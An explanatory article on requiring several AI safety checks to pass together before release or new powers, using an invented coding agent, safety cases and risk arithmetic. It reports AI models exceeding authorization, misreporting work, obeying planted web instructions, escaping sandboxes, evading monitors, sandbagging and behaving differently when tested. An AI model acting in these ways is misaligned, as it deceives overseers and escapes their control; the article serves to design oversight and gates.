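# Requiring several safety measures to pass together before an AI model is released or given new powers

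## What it means to require several safety measures to pass together

Companies that build large AI models usually release them in steps. They test a model, let their own staff use it, perhaps offer it to a few customers, and only then open it to the public. Along the way they decide what it may do, such as run code, send email or browse the web. A gate is a point in this process where the model gets a wider release or a new power only if it meets stated conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the gates the company uses. OpenAI moves its models from research to staff use to outside use and requires a safety review before each move. It held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

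A model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, so the decision to release it or give it new powers normally depends on several results, and the developer has to choose how to combine them. The strictest option is to require every condition to hold, so that a single failure blocks approval. This is called a conjunctive rule, because logicians call a statement of the form "A and B and C" a conjunction.

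### An invented example

Take an invented laboratory that has built a coding agent, meaning an AI model that works through programming tasks by itself over many steps. At present the agent must ask a person each time it needs the live internet. The laboratory is deciding whether to let it go online without asking, and will do so only if all five of these conditions hold (the numbers are invented too):

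| What the laboratory measures | Condition for internet access without asking |
|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent exceeds its authorization | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent misreports its work | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts in which the agent obeys instructions planted in a web page | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Staged violations that the monitor catches | at least 95% |
| Time for a halt to take effect | 60 seconds at most, in every drill |

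An agent exceeds its authorization when, for instance, it finds a password in a file and uses it without having been given that access. It misreports its work when it tells the user that the tests passed but never ran them. Planted instructions are text that a stranger puts on a web page, hoping that a visiting agent will obey it ("send me the contents of this folder"). The monitor is a separate program, often another AI model, that reads what the agent does and flags possible violations. Staff test the monitor by staging violations and counting how many it catches. They also run drills in which they order a halt and time how long it takes.

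Each entry on the left is a measure, a quantity the laboratory observes in tests or in use. The number on the right is a threshold, the value of the measure at which the decision changes. A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that triggers a predetermined response when met. Suppose the laboratory grants the access, then finds the agent exceeding its authorization in 3 of 1,000 tasks. If that result ends the access under the laboratory's rules, the limit that was a condition for granting access is now also a tripwire.

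The example is close to real practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restructured its research systems, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests for whether agents get around restrictions, exceed their permissions, or conceal the obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task.

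A conjunctive rule covers only the measures that can block approval. A laboratory will measure plenty of other things, and most of them should not affect the decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, separates mandatory release measures from diagnostic ones that engineers use to find faults. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) builds the same distinction into software for systems that answer questions from a store of documents. Users mark each measure as "observe", "review" or "block", and a measure marked "observe" normally has no effect on the decision. However, a fixed list of critical findings, including leaked secrets, will block a release even if somebody has marked them "observe" by mistake.

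### One rule seen from two sides

The laboratory could write "unlock only if all five pass". It could also write "block if any one fails", which is the wording in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), where a gate blocks if any configured measure breaches its threshold. These are the same rule, and two measures are enough to see why:

| Authorization limit | Monitor limit | Do all pass? | Does any fail? | Internet access |
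|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | yes | no | on |
| pass | fail | no | yes | off |
| fail | pass | no | yes | off |
| fail | fail | no | yes | off |

In every row, "Do all pass?" and "Does any fail?" have opposite answers. By De Morgan's law, not (A and B) is the same as (not A) or (not B), and this holds for any number of measures. Five pass-or-fail measures have 32 possible combinations of results, and only one of them allows access. So a developer that requires every measure to pass before granting a power has already accepted that any one failure is grounds for taking it away, provided that the developer holds the model to the same limits afterwards.

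The table has no row for a missing result. Suppose the staff never ran the halt drill. Then the five measures have not all passed, but none has failed. Software that checks for five passes keeps the agent offline, while software that checks only for a failure releases it. The two rules agree only once every measure has a result. *AGO AI Quality Gate* never counts missing evidence in favour of release, and the outcome is either "not evaluable" or a review by a person. The invented laboratory would likewise be wise to treat a missing drill as a failed one.

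A developer can also loosen the rule by requiring, say, four passes out of five. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies gates that require a model to pass at least r of k tests, including the case where r equals k and every test must pass. The paper criticizes the all-pass convention for guarding against clearing a bad model while ignoring the chance of rejecting a good one. That risk is real, and its size depends on the tests' error rates. But a four-of-five rule treats the measures as interchangeable, and here they are not. If only the halt drill failed, the rule would still allow the agent onto the live internet, even though the laboratory could not reliably stop it.

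### Alarms that wait for several signals

"Conjunctive tripwire" can also mean an alarm that goes off only when several signals all indicate a problem. Developers have good reason to want one, because a single detector raises many false alarms, and staff who have repeatedly investigated false alarms will be slow to respond to the next alarm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketched a two-stage monitor in a 2024 plan for its safeguards. A small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. This monitor requires two signals if the company acts only when both models flag a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) describes a looser version. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and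 tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

A conjunctive gate grants permission only when several measures all pass, so each added condition makes release harder. An alarm that stops a model only when several warnings occur together also joins its conditions with "and", but each signal added to it makes halting harder.

Suppose the agent starts exceeding its authorization in 1 task out of 50, twenty times the limit, while the other four measures stay within their limits. Under a "halt if any fails" rule, the agent loses its access. An alarm that requires all five measures to fail would not go off. Each measure can pass or fail, so there are 32 possible combinations. At least one measure fails in 31 of them, but this alarm would go off in only one. Someone who misreads "conjunctive tripwire" in a policy as this kind of alarm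 would therefore replace a strict rule with a very lax one, even if every threshold stayed the same.

The laboratory can require agreement about whether a single event happened. For example, it might ask a second model to confirm a suspected violation before counting it towards the authorization measure. Once the violations are counted, breaching any one of the five limits should still be enough to end the access.

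### Why a good average is not enough

Another way to combine results is to turn them into scores, give each a weight and add them up. The drawback is that a high score on one measure can then make up for a low score on another.

Among other measures, the laboratory requires the agent to ignore planted instructions in more than 99% of attempts and the monitor to catch at least 95% of staged violations. Suppose a designer replaces these two limits with a single requirement that the scores average at least 97%, which is the average of the limits. An agent then ignores planted instructions only 95% of the time, so it obeys 5 in 100, five times what the laboratory meant to allow. If the monitor catches every staged violation, the average is (95 + 100) / 2 = 97.5%, and the agent goes online despite failing the first of the original requirements.

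Changing the weights changes which agents can pass overall while failing one measure, but some still can. If planted instructions get 60% of the weight, the passing score becomes 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 95 = 97.4. The agent now scores 97.0 and stays offline, but an agent that obeys 4 in 100 planted instructions, also with a perfect monitor, scores 97.6 and passes.

A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a system against seven conditions, one of which is a violation rate of at most 1%. It returns a "hard pass", which is true only if the system meets all seven, and a "soft score", which is the fraction it meets. A system with a violation rate of 50% that meets the other six conditions fails the hard pass but still gets a soft score of 6/7, or about 0.86.

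One might object that the trade in the planted-instructions example was a good one. If the monitor catches every case in which the agent obeys a planted instruction, no attempt succeeds unnoticed. An agent exactly at both limits obeys 1 planted instruction in 100, and its monitor misses 5% of those cases, so 1 attempt in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed. By this measure, the agent that obeys more often is safer.

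The arithmetic is correct but assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as staged ones, and that the monitor catches them in time to prevent the damage. A laboratory that believes both can measure how often the agent obeys a planted instruction and the monitor misses it, and add a limit on that combined rate, while keeping a separate limit on each failure in case the belief is wrong. OpenAI similarly says it uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any single safeguard.

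Averages are useful for ranking systems. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for judging generative AI in businesses such as banks, ranks candidate systems by a weighted index and keeps that index separate from a gate that is "conjunctive by design". Letting strengths make up for weaknesses is a reasonable way to choose the better of two systems, but a poor way to decide whether a bank may rely on either of them.

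### From Bostrom's tripwires to company policies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced tripwires to AI safety in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. His tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge, with a mechanism that shuts the system down if it shows signs of dangerous activity. They can monitor a system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes. For behaviour, Bostrom imagines a fake internet socket, the "Ethernet port of Eden", that triggers a shutdown if the system tries to use it. For abilities, the developers slow or pause a system that improves unexpectedly fast or comes close to a dangerous level of skill. For internal processes, a tripwire can check for signs such as a change in how the system represents its own goals.

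Bostrom doubted that tripwires could contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around them, and recommended them mainly as an extra safeguard during development. He also pointed out that even a working tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on.

Nearly a decade later the idea entered company policy in a different form. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities. Anthropic published such a policy that September, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts it as the first of its kind from any company, followed since by 11 others. In September 2024 Karnofsky set out the general scheme in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calling it "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they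 are not.

His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. The "then" half of the commitment therefore requires both conditions to hold together.

Karnofsky called capability X a "tripwire capability", and his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six, including the ability to automate AI research. He noted that companies had so far barely explained how they chose theirs. Crossing one of Bostrom's earlier tripwires stops the machine, whereas crossing one of Karnofsky's obliges the developer to have better protections. The invented laboratory uses both ideas. Its five conditions must be met before the agent gets a new power, and the agent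 loses that power if any one of them later fails.

Two releases in April 2026 show how a written threshold can determine whether a company's policy requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, then introduced new safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done better on a cyberattack test, completing it in 6 of 10 attempts against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber ability, so nothing in it was triggered, and any precautions the company took with that model were a matter of judgement.

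Even with a threshold in place, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy that February and reported that preset capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite, wrote in a post on version 3 of the policy (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a badly chosen one can push a company towards the wrong action.

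OpenAI's leaders have since moved towards firmer conditions. The company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, calls for shared safety standards. According to Mint's report on the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The burden of proof would therefore be on the developer, who could not proceed on an ambiguous result.

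## Choosing what the gate guards and what it measures

A developer can derive conditions like the invented laboratory's five by following four steps. It names the power it may grant and who will get it, lists the ways that power could cause harm, states a claim that would rule out each harm, and looks for a measure that tests each claim.

### From a power to a list of measures

"Internet access" is too vague a starting point. Even an agent that may only read web pages can leak a password by putting it in the address of a page it requests. So the laboratory writes down exactly what it is deciding: whether the tested version of the agent, working on programming tasks for the laboratory's engineers, may connect to the live internet without asking a person first. If the laboratory later wants to offer the agent to customers, it has to draw up the list again, because customers will bring different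 tasks and some will try to misuse the agent.

The stage of development matters too. OpenAI depends more on monitoring and sandboxes (closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach) during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains broader access, safety depends more on how it behaves when nothing physically stops it.

Incidents in other systems are a good source of ideas for the list of harms. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. A web page might do the same to a coding agent. Developers can also use other models to find harms. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other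 people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Possible harm | Claim that would rule it out | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into systems that nobody gave it access to | It stays within its authorization | Tasks in which it exceeds its authorization |
| An engineer relies on tests that the agent never ran | It reports its work truthfully | Tasks in which it misreports its work |
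| A stranger takes control of it through a web page | It ignores planted instructions | Attempts in which it obeys them |
| A violation goes unnoticed while the damage grows | The monitor notices violations | Staged violations that the monitor catches |
| Staff notice a violation but cannot stop it | A halt works quickly | Time for a halt to take effect |
| Several agents join in something that nobody authorized | Agents refuse unauthorized requests from other agents | None yet |
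| The agent behaves well only when it recognizes a test | Its behaviour in tests carries over to real work | None yet |

The laboratory has no measure for the claims about cooperating agents and about recognizing tests, but it should keep them on the list as gaps. Such a gap is more dangerous than the missing halt drill discussed earlier, because there the laboratory knew it lacked a result and could treat the drill as failed. If nobody has written a test for cooperating agents, the agent can pass all five conditions and go online before anyone has checked that claim.

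The laboratory can close a gap in its tests by building a new one, as OpenAI has done for unauthorized coordination between agents. It can also limit the power it grants. For example, if only one agent may be online at a time, agents cannot coordinate over the internet. If the laboratory does neither, someone with the authority can accept the risk in writing.

The list will also grow after the gate opens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

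### How a safety case supplies the list

Engineers in other industries use a more formal version of this exercise called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this agent can safely use the internet", and divides it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough to test. The middle column of the table above lists claims this narrow, and the measures in the right column supply the evidence.

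*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simple safety case for a widely available AI model. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries (an inability argument). The developer then names a series of dangerous abilities as red lines and gives evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

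*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the research centre GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, presents an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument begins with risk models, which are accounts of how the AI model could contribute to harm. From each risk model, the developer derives proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for a real attack because nobody can try one. The developer then defines the settings for each test and connects the results to the main claim.

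An invented case shows how the branches of such an argument fit together. Suppose a developer worries about two attacks. In one, an amateur uses the model to steal a small company's customer data. In the other, a skilled gang uses it to find an unknown flaw in popular software and exploit it. The developer tests each step twice, once with the model working alone and once with a security expert helping it:

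| Attack | Step | Model alone | Model with expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur steals data | Enter the company's network | succeeds | succeeds |
| Amateur steals data | Get from there to the customer database | fails | fails |
| Gang exploits a flaw | Find an unknown flaw | fails | succeeds |
| Gang exploits a flaw | Turn the flaw into a working attack | fails | succeeds |

To show that the model cannot do a step, the developer needs it to fail in every setting, since a single success proves the ability. To rule out an attack, one impossible step is enough, because the attack needs all of its steps. And to support the main claim, the developer has to rule out every attack. In logical notation, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one":

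∀ attack ∃ step ∀ setting: the model fails.

Here the amateur never reaches the database, so the developer can rule out the theft. The gang can complete both of its steps with expert help, so the main claim fails. If the developer had tested the model only on its own, it would have ruled out both attacks and wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

The branch where one failure is enough to rule out the attack needs the most care. The argument that the amateur would fail rests entirely on the model's inability to reach the database. If the next version can reach it, the argument no longer holds, even if every other result is the same. The argument also fails if the amateur can get past that step with a tool downloaded from elsewhere. A cautious developer would want the model to fail at two separate steps before ruling out the attack.

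The template is presented as a proof of concept, and others have since extended the approach. Researchers at the UK institute have sketched a safety case based on controlling a model, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Inability arguments have become harder to make because some models plainly have the abilities in question.

### When the model can already do harm

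The "High" level mentioned earlier covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Above it, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" level for models that could open up new routes, and requires safeguards for these models during development as well as before deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI cannot argue that they are too weak to be dangerous.

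A capability test shows how much protection a model needs, but not whether the protection works. If failing a hacking test were a condition of release, a capable model would never meet it, however good its safeguards. The developer has to replace that condition with others rather than simply drop it, and may need them before the capability result is certain. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest controls to an Astra model that was only suspected of having reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until the company had upgraded the systems they ran on.

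*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four categories of argument that a developer can make for a model's safety, including inability and strong control. One sound argument is enough in principle. For example, a model that cannot get past its controls is safe even if it is able and willing to do damage. But no argument is certain, so developers combine several in practice.

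Anthropic explored this situation in 2024 with safety-case sketches for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. They also cannot rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine its monitors. A low score on a capability test is therefore less reassuring, because the model might be hiding what it can do.

### Five kinds of measure

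The measures available to a developer fall into five kinds: dangerous capability, tendency to misbehave, strength of safeguards, ease of monitoring, and security.

Capability is what a model could do, and tendency is how often it misbehaves. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tendencies. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These two problems are close to the invented laboratory's first two measures, and a capability test would have missed both.

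The halt drill measures the strength of safeguards, which is how well the protections around a model hold up when something goes wrong. Strong safeguards can make a model's tendencies look better than they are, because an action that a filter blocks does no damage and may never appear in the statistics. The laboratory should therefore count attempts to exceed authorization as well as successes. Mowshowitz similarly wants OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model strategically abandons it.

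Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It depends on the model as well as the monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that writes "I'll delete the failing test" is easier to catch than one that just deletes it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. It therefore proposes that the criteria for passing a first shared capability threshold focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

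The laboratory requires the monitor to catch 95% of staged violations, but the catch rate depends on both the agent's monitorability and the monitor's strength as a safeguard. If the rate falls from 96% to 90% after an update to the agent, and the monitor and staged cases are unchanged, the agent has become harder to monitor. If the laboratory also replaced the monitor, it cannot tell which change caused the drop.

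A monitor that flags every action would also pass this requirement, because it would catch every staged violation, but nobody could work with it. A common remedy is g-mean², which multiplies the share of violations caught by the share of innocent actions left alone. A monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent actions scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on measures to use alongside g-mean² when judging monitorability. As a condition for a gate, the product has the same fault as an average, because fewer false alarms can make up for missed violations. A monitor that catches only 86% of violations but never raises a false alarm scores 0.86, which is higher than the score of the monitor that catches 95%. The laboratory can avoid the problem more simply by testing the monitor at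 the alarm setting that staff will use.

Security concerns whether the model or an outsider can get past the boundaries around the model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. They also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

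The five kinds help a reviewer check whether a list of conditions is complete. The invented laboratory has no condition on capability, which is defensible because it already assumes the agent can do damage. Its lack of a security condition is harder to defend, because anyone who takes over the agent through a web page can reach whatever the agent can reach inside the laboratory. The laboratory should record this as another gap and, until it has a security test, keep passwords and other sensitive files off the machines where the agent runs.

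### OpenAI's conditions for continuing training

Safety cases for AI began with decisions about release, but a model can do harm while it is still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards good results. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

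Its technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express. For alignment, developers should review the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and make sure graders penalize attempts to cheat. For containment, they should have models from the training run attack the sandboxes, the systems that host them, and every service the model could reach, including stored copies of web pages. For monitoring, they should watch the model live with a system that misses few violations and can pause a run automatically. They should also keep records that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter.

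Many of these are yes-or-no conditions. One is that automated graders must not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the model might learn to write it while still cheating. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. A gate can include a condition like this alongside measured ones, and a reviewer can check it by inspecting the training code.

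Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds above which the result blocks progress. This is the gap in the last row of the laboratory's table. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It also found that models that reasoned a lot about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so developers cannot correct for it by lowering every score.

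OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. That helps a developer choose between two models, but it helps less with a gate, where the laboratory needs to know whether one agent exceeds its authorization in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks in real use. If the agent recognizes too many of the tests as tests, the laboratory could treat its other results as missing and keep the agent offline until it has passed more realistic ones.

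Beyond the technical safeguards, the guidelines cover how the company makes decisions and investigates incidents. Mowshowitz's outline includes written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He calls the full version a good list to aspire to, but would not accept it as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, which covers only those that somebody thought of. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover use of the model by staff or customers.

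OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month assessment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The answers depend on one another, since finding no attempts in internal use is only weak evidence that there were none if subversive reasoning would be undetectable.

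### Which measures should be able to block approval

A laboratory that follows this procedure will soon have more measures than it wants to make conditions for passing the gate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* separates mandatory measures from diagnostic ones. It also distinguishes outcome measures, such as whether the agent succeeded or caused a catastrophe, from process measures, such as how often the agent broke a constraint or how much of its activity the logs captured. A gate for agents needs both kinds, because an agent that finishes its task by using a stolen password still raises its success rate.

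To decide whether a measure should be mandatory, the laboratory can ask whether a bad result on that measure alone would be enough reason to keep the agent offline. Taking ten minutes to halt the agent would be enough. Engineers may want to know why the agent took more steps than usual to finish its tasks, but the laboratory would not keep it offline for that, so the number of steps is a diagnostic measure. The laboratory should classify each measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to reclassify whichever one the agent has just failed.

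Some measures, such as the completeness of logs, are less obvious. Incomplete logs harm nobody directly, but if they miss a fifth of the agent's actions, the laboratory may undercount violations. It can make complete logs a requirement for accepting the authorization result, as it did with recognition of tests. Incomplete logs can then keep the agent offline even though none of the five conditions sets a limit on them.

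Each mandatory condition can catch a problem that the others miss, but it also gives a safe agent another chance to fail by bad luck (a false block). A new condition is worth adding despite that risk if it tests a claim that no other condition tests, as a security condition would. If the laboratory has a second set of planted instructions similar to the first, it would probably do better to pool the two sets and estimate one rate more precisely than to give the second set its own pass mark.

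Conditions also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. A developer may accept that expense for a model that can break into computer networks and reject it for one that only sorts support tickets. Both decisions can be reasonable, provided the developer keeps any claim it doesn't measure on its list of gaps.

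### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model at release. Aircraft, they argue, are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests. On this view, a safety case should start with the design and continue until the system is retired.

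The objection applies to the invented laboratory, whose five conditions all test a finished agent and its controls. None covers whether the laboratory trained the agent to ask before using a password, or whether it could have kept passwords out of the agent's reach. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, then reduce it, and only then decide whether to accept what remains. A laboratory that starts with testing may spend months measuring a danger it could have removed.

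The paper also finds missing steps in the arguments. In the cyber template, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The same step is easy to skip in a gate. "The agent exceeded its authorization in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks" supports "the agent will stay within its authorization at work" only if the test tasks resemble the work, so the laboratory needs to say why it thinks they do.

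Feakins and colleagues also criticize a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its setting. A gate with five fixed limits looks like such a standard. The laboratory can reply that it fixes the limits for one decision so that nobody can move them under pressure, and reviews them when the agent, its users or its powers change. This answers the objection only if the reviews happen. Otherwise the safety case becomes what critics call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

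Defenders of the early AI work have other answers. The 2024 papers offered an illustration and a proof of concept, and the cyber template aimed to state the arguments that developers had left implicit in their tests. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines also cover training, which partly answers the complaint about timing. The older industries also have advantages that AI lacks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no established standards for deriving safety requirements, and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to such uncertain systems. They also say the existing work has rigorous evaluation methods.

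The criticism is strongest where it asks for things that developers could do now. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches before he quit, has also urged AI companies to bring in expertise from industries that manage high-risk systems. Those industries commonly keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the organization has done about it. The laboratory's entry for the gap about cooperating agents might read: "Only one agent is online at a time. We have no test yet. The head of security accepts the remaining risk until the test is due in March."

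## Setting the threshold for each measure

The coding agent's five limits still need reasons. A laboratory that requires "fewer than 1 in 1,000" should be able to explain why it did not choose 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. It can choose a limit by working back from the harm it would tolerate, comparing the agent with something familiar, tracking how fast models are improving, or deciding that a certain violation must practically never happen. These methods need different evidence and can give very different limits for the same measure.

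### Working back from tolerable harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the harm a model could cause. A regulator or developer decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* turns this into arithmetic. For each kind of attack:

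expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

To find what AI adds, the developer works this out for each attack with and without AI, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up the differences. It then multiplies the total by a factor for how openly it releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers. The paper's calculations use 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its protections.

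Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The paper assumes that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, which makes $100 billion. It then supposes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts. It gives these extra attempts a 60% chance of success, the rate at which the model completed the cyberattack test mentioned earlier, a simulated attack on a company network. The added harm is:

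0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

This counts only the extra attempts, so there is no baseline to subtract. It leaves out any added damage from the original 50,000 attempts. If the criminals behind those attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would do another $20 billion of damage.

The total for public access across ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a single incident in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's AI law, SB 53. To get below that threshold, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 / 67.9). On the paper's assumptions, offering the model only to vetted customers would reduce the total to $0.32 billion. But the exposure factors are guesses, so an auditor would have to find out how many impostors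 get through the vetting, how often users get around the filters, and how easily a thief could steal the model.

Most of the other inputs are also uncertain. The ten rows add up to $500 billion of cybercrime a year by assumption, and the estimate of that total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody has measured how many extra attempts AI causes. For the ransomware row, multiplying the estimated chances of each step in an attack gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

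Even so, the result for public access is fairly robust, because the lowest estimate of cybercrime still gives $13.6 billion, far above the reference. The result for vetted customers is much closer to the reference, reaching $0.63 billion with the highest estimate, so a modest error in the exposure factors could reverse it. The method is good for ruling out an option that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, but too imprecise for choosing between a requirement of 1.5% and one of 3%.

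The paper does not offer a limit for biological weapons. Researchers can check their guesses about cyberattacks against breach reports and simulated networks, but almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times. Nobody has observed one succeed completely, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, but they have no events to correct those estimates against.

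Tests of the models do not fill this gap. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology on which experts score about 22%, but an attacker must also obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and must succeed at every stage. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole process. People's protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be noise, or the model may have recognized the trial and given less help than it could. The paper therefore only describes the evidence needed to set a limit, mainly estimates of how much AI helps with the physical stages.

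Once a developer has decided how much total risk is tolerable, it has to divide that total among its measures. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is nearly the same total. Under the old system, giving a newly discovered fourth hazard its own limit of 30 in a million would have raised the total without anyone deciding that it should rise. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it adds a condition to its gate and gives that condition a new allowance for harm.

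### Comparing with something familiar

Comparison avoids the need to put a price on harm. The developer picks a reference, such as the previous model, and requires the new one to be no worse by more than a small amount, d. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority limit and use it to test whether a new drug works nearly as well as an old one:

new rate ≤ old rate + d

Suppose the previous version of the coding agent exceeded its authorization in 4 of 10,000 tasks, and the laboratory sets d at 2 in 10,000. The new version may then exceed its authorization in at most 6 of 10,000 tasks. To apply the limit, the laboratory has to run the same tests on both versions, and run enough of them to tell such small rates apart.

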